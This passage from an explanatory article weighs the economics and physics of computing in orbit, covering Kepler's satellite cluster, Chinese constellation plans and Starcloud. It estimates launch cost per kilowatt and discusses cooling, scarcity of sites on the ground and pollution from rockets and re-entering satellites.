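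China's plans are growing too. When Three-Body launched, China Daily (2025) put the eventual total at 1,000 quadrillion operations per second. By February 2026, Zhejiang Lab expected a hundred times as much from a similar number of satellites. Each would need about 100,000 TOPS, over 130 times as much as the most powerful one now in orbit. The lab hopes to have about 100 satellites by 2027 and around 1,000 by 2032.

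### Distributed computing or a data centre

The trade site DCD asks in a headline whether orbital computing systems are data centres or "just distributed LEO compute" (DCD's *Orbital data centers?*). The second description fits Kepler's cluster better. A data centre puts many machines in one place to share power, cooling and a fast network. Kepler's ten computers each have their own power and cooling, and the network between them is slow by data-centre standards. They resemble the small servers that telephone companies place around a country to be near customers.

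The name matters because the two kinds of system have different competitors. Customers choose distributed computing in orbit over sending all their raw data to the ground so that they can get an answer sooner or transmit less. An orbital data centre competes with data centres on the ground, and most of its customers would also be on the ground, asking questions unrelated to satellites.

Ling (2026), in *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit*, makes a similar distinction between countries. SpaceX sees orbit as a way around the limits on building on Earth, while China hopes to process satellite data where it originates. Li Chao, a chief engineer at Zhejiang Lab, expects more than 3,000 imaging satellites by 2032, which would produce about 300 petabytes a day. The division isn't complete, because ADA Space also wants to serve users on the ground and has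 reserved 400 of its planned 2,800 satellites for training, according to Deng (2026) in *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*.

### Do small clusters lead to large ones?

Supporters of orbital data centres see systems like Kepler's as a first step. They expect customers with data already in orbit to pay for the early computers, operators to learn to run them, and the satellites to grow as costs fall. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an economic analysis, supports part of this view. It treats a constellation of small linked computers as more realistic than one giant spacecraft, with one satellite in every group handling traffic to the ground. Kepler's network already has a similar structure.

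A system that reduces how much data customers send to Earth can grow into a cheap source of computing only if sunlight is plentiful, launches are cheap, cooling is workable and sites on the ground are scarce.

#### Sunlight

In a dawn-dusk orbit, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts almost all the time. A solar farm on the ground averages perhaps 220 watts per square metre because of nights, clouds and low Sun. The same panel therefore collects about six times as much energy in orbit.

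This is the strongest of the four premises, but it proves less than it appears to. An operator on the ground can install six times as many panels, with batteries for the night, without launching any of them, and can also buy power from other sources. The most useful orbits are also limited, since nearly every project would use the same narrow dawn-dusk band.

#### Launch cost

The yearly cost of launching a kilowatt of computing is

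K = p m / L

Here p is the launch price per kilogram, m is the satellite's mass in kilograms per kilowatt, and L is its life in years. Suppose a satellite lasts five years and weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt, which is very light. A Kepler satellite weighs over 1,000 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, though much of that mass is for the relay.

- At $7,000 per kilogram, about what SpaceX charges small customers who share a rocket, K is $28,000 a year.
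- At $1,500, roughly the list price for a full Falcon Heavy, K is $6,000.
- At $200, which Google's paper on its orbital design suggests is possible by the mid-2030s, K is $800.

A kilowatt of electricity for a year costs about $700 on the ground, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launch prices therefore have to fall to about $175 per kilogram for a launch to cost no more than the electricity it replaces, not counting the cost of the satellite.

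Even free electricity would save relatively little, because the chips cost far more than the power to run them. If a 120-kilowatt rack costs $3 million and lasts five years, the hardware costs $5,000 per kilowatt each year, and electricity makes up about an eighth of the combined cost. An orbital operator has to buy the same chips and would save only part of that eighth.

The short life makes this worse. Operators on the ground also replace their chips every few years, but they keep the building, the cooling and the power connection. In orbit, the solar panels and radiators burn up with the old chips. Nobody can replace a broken part either, so if 5% of the GPUs failed each year, only about 77% would still be working after five years.

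#### Cooling

Starcloud plans to include cooling equipment in its 200-kilowatt design and liquid-cooled servers in the one after it. This seems to contradict the company's argument that its satellites avoid the complicated cooling systems that data centres need on the ground.

The International Space Station has pumped heat to large radiators for decades and can get rid of about 70 kilowatts, so the physics isn't in doubt. Doing this is harder with a light, cheap satellite that nobody can repair. ADA Space's October satellites will test a 10-kilowatt liquid system with unfolding radiators, according to Deng. That is about 40 times the heat from one Kepler satellite's modules but only a twelfth of what a 72-GPU rack gives off.

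#### Scarce sites on the ground

Demand for computing is rising quickly. NVIDIA says that token use has grown more than 35-fold this year. Deutscher reports that the largest data-centre campuses now under construction will use as much electricity as several million homes. Local opposition is also growing. In October 2026, DCD reported that a senator in Virginia had proposed a three-year statewide ban on new data centres.

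Avoiding delay is the best economic argument for computing in orbit. On the figures above, a company that has bought chips but can't connect them to power loses about $5,000 per kilowatt for each year they sit idle. Launching that kilowatt would cost $4,000 at $200 per kilogram, so it could be cheaper than waiting a year. If the price were $7,000 per kilogram, the launch would cost $140,000 and the company would do better to wait. The shortage of sites on the ground therefore strengthens the case for orbit only if launches are already cheap.

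Companies building in orbit face shortages too. Starcloud will spend part of its new funding on booking rockets, and its reported launch partner, SpaceX, is building a competing satellite. A company blocked from building in Virginia can also build in another state or country.

Large fleets also need enough capacity to send data to the ground. A link of 2.2 gigabits per second could carry nearly 70 million tokens of text every second, so the limit would hardly affect a chatbot in orbit. Video and large datasets need much more capacity. *Orbital Data Centers* finds that lasers between satellites don't remove this limit, because traffic for users on Earth still has to come down through the ground links.

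#### Pollution

A gigawatt of computing at 20 kilograms per kilowatt weighs 20,000 tonnes. If the hardware lasts five years, the operator has to launch 4,000 tonnes a year to maintain that capacity, or about 40 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Starcloud's 20 gigawatts would need about 800 flights a year.

Carbon dioxide isn't the main concern. Each flight would release very roughly 3,000 tonnes, so 40 flights would release roughly 120,000 tonnes. That is about 3% of what a gas-fired power station emits to supply a gigawatt for a year. Making the satellites and the fuel would add to the total.

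The effects high in the atmosphere are less certain. Rockets leave soot in the stratosphere, where it lasts much longer than near the ground. Satellites leave metal particles when they burn up, and researchers reported in 2023 that about a tenth of the stratospheric sulphuric acid particles they sampled contained metals from spacecraft. With Starcloud's fleet, another 80,000 tonnes of satellites would re-enter the atmosphere each year, several times the mass of incoming meteoric material. Aluminium oxide in the particles they leave could damage the ozone layer, but scientists don't yet know by how much. A regulator might therefore limit large fleets even if they became profitable.

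#### What Kepler's cluster can test

Kepler's satellites provide almost no evidence on these four premises. They run on constant sunlight, but so did many earlier satellites. They flew at today's launch prices, and their modules give off too little heat to test the cooling that a full rack needs. A shortage of land in Virginia doesn't bring Kepler customers, because the work it offers starts with data from space.

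The cluster is more useful for testing whether ordinary commercial processors can run for years without repair while software moves work away from the ones that fail, which is an assumption behind all the large projects. Kepler has 40 such processors, all launched on the same day into the kind of orbit planned for the large projects. If the company published how many still worked after each year, other designers could replace the assumed 5% failure rate with a measured one. They would still have to adjust it for larger chips, which run hotter and have far more memory for radiation to disturb.
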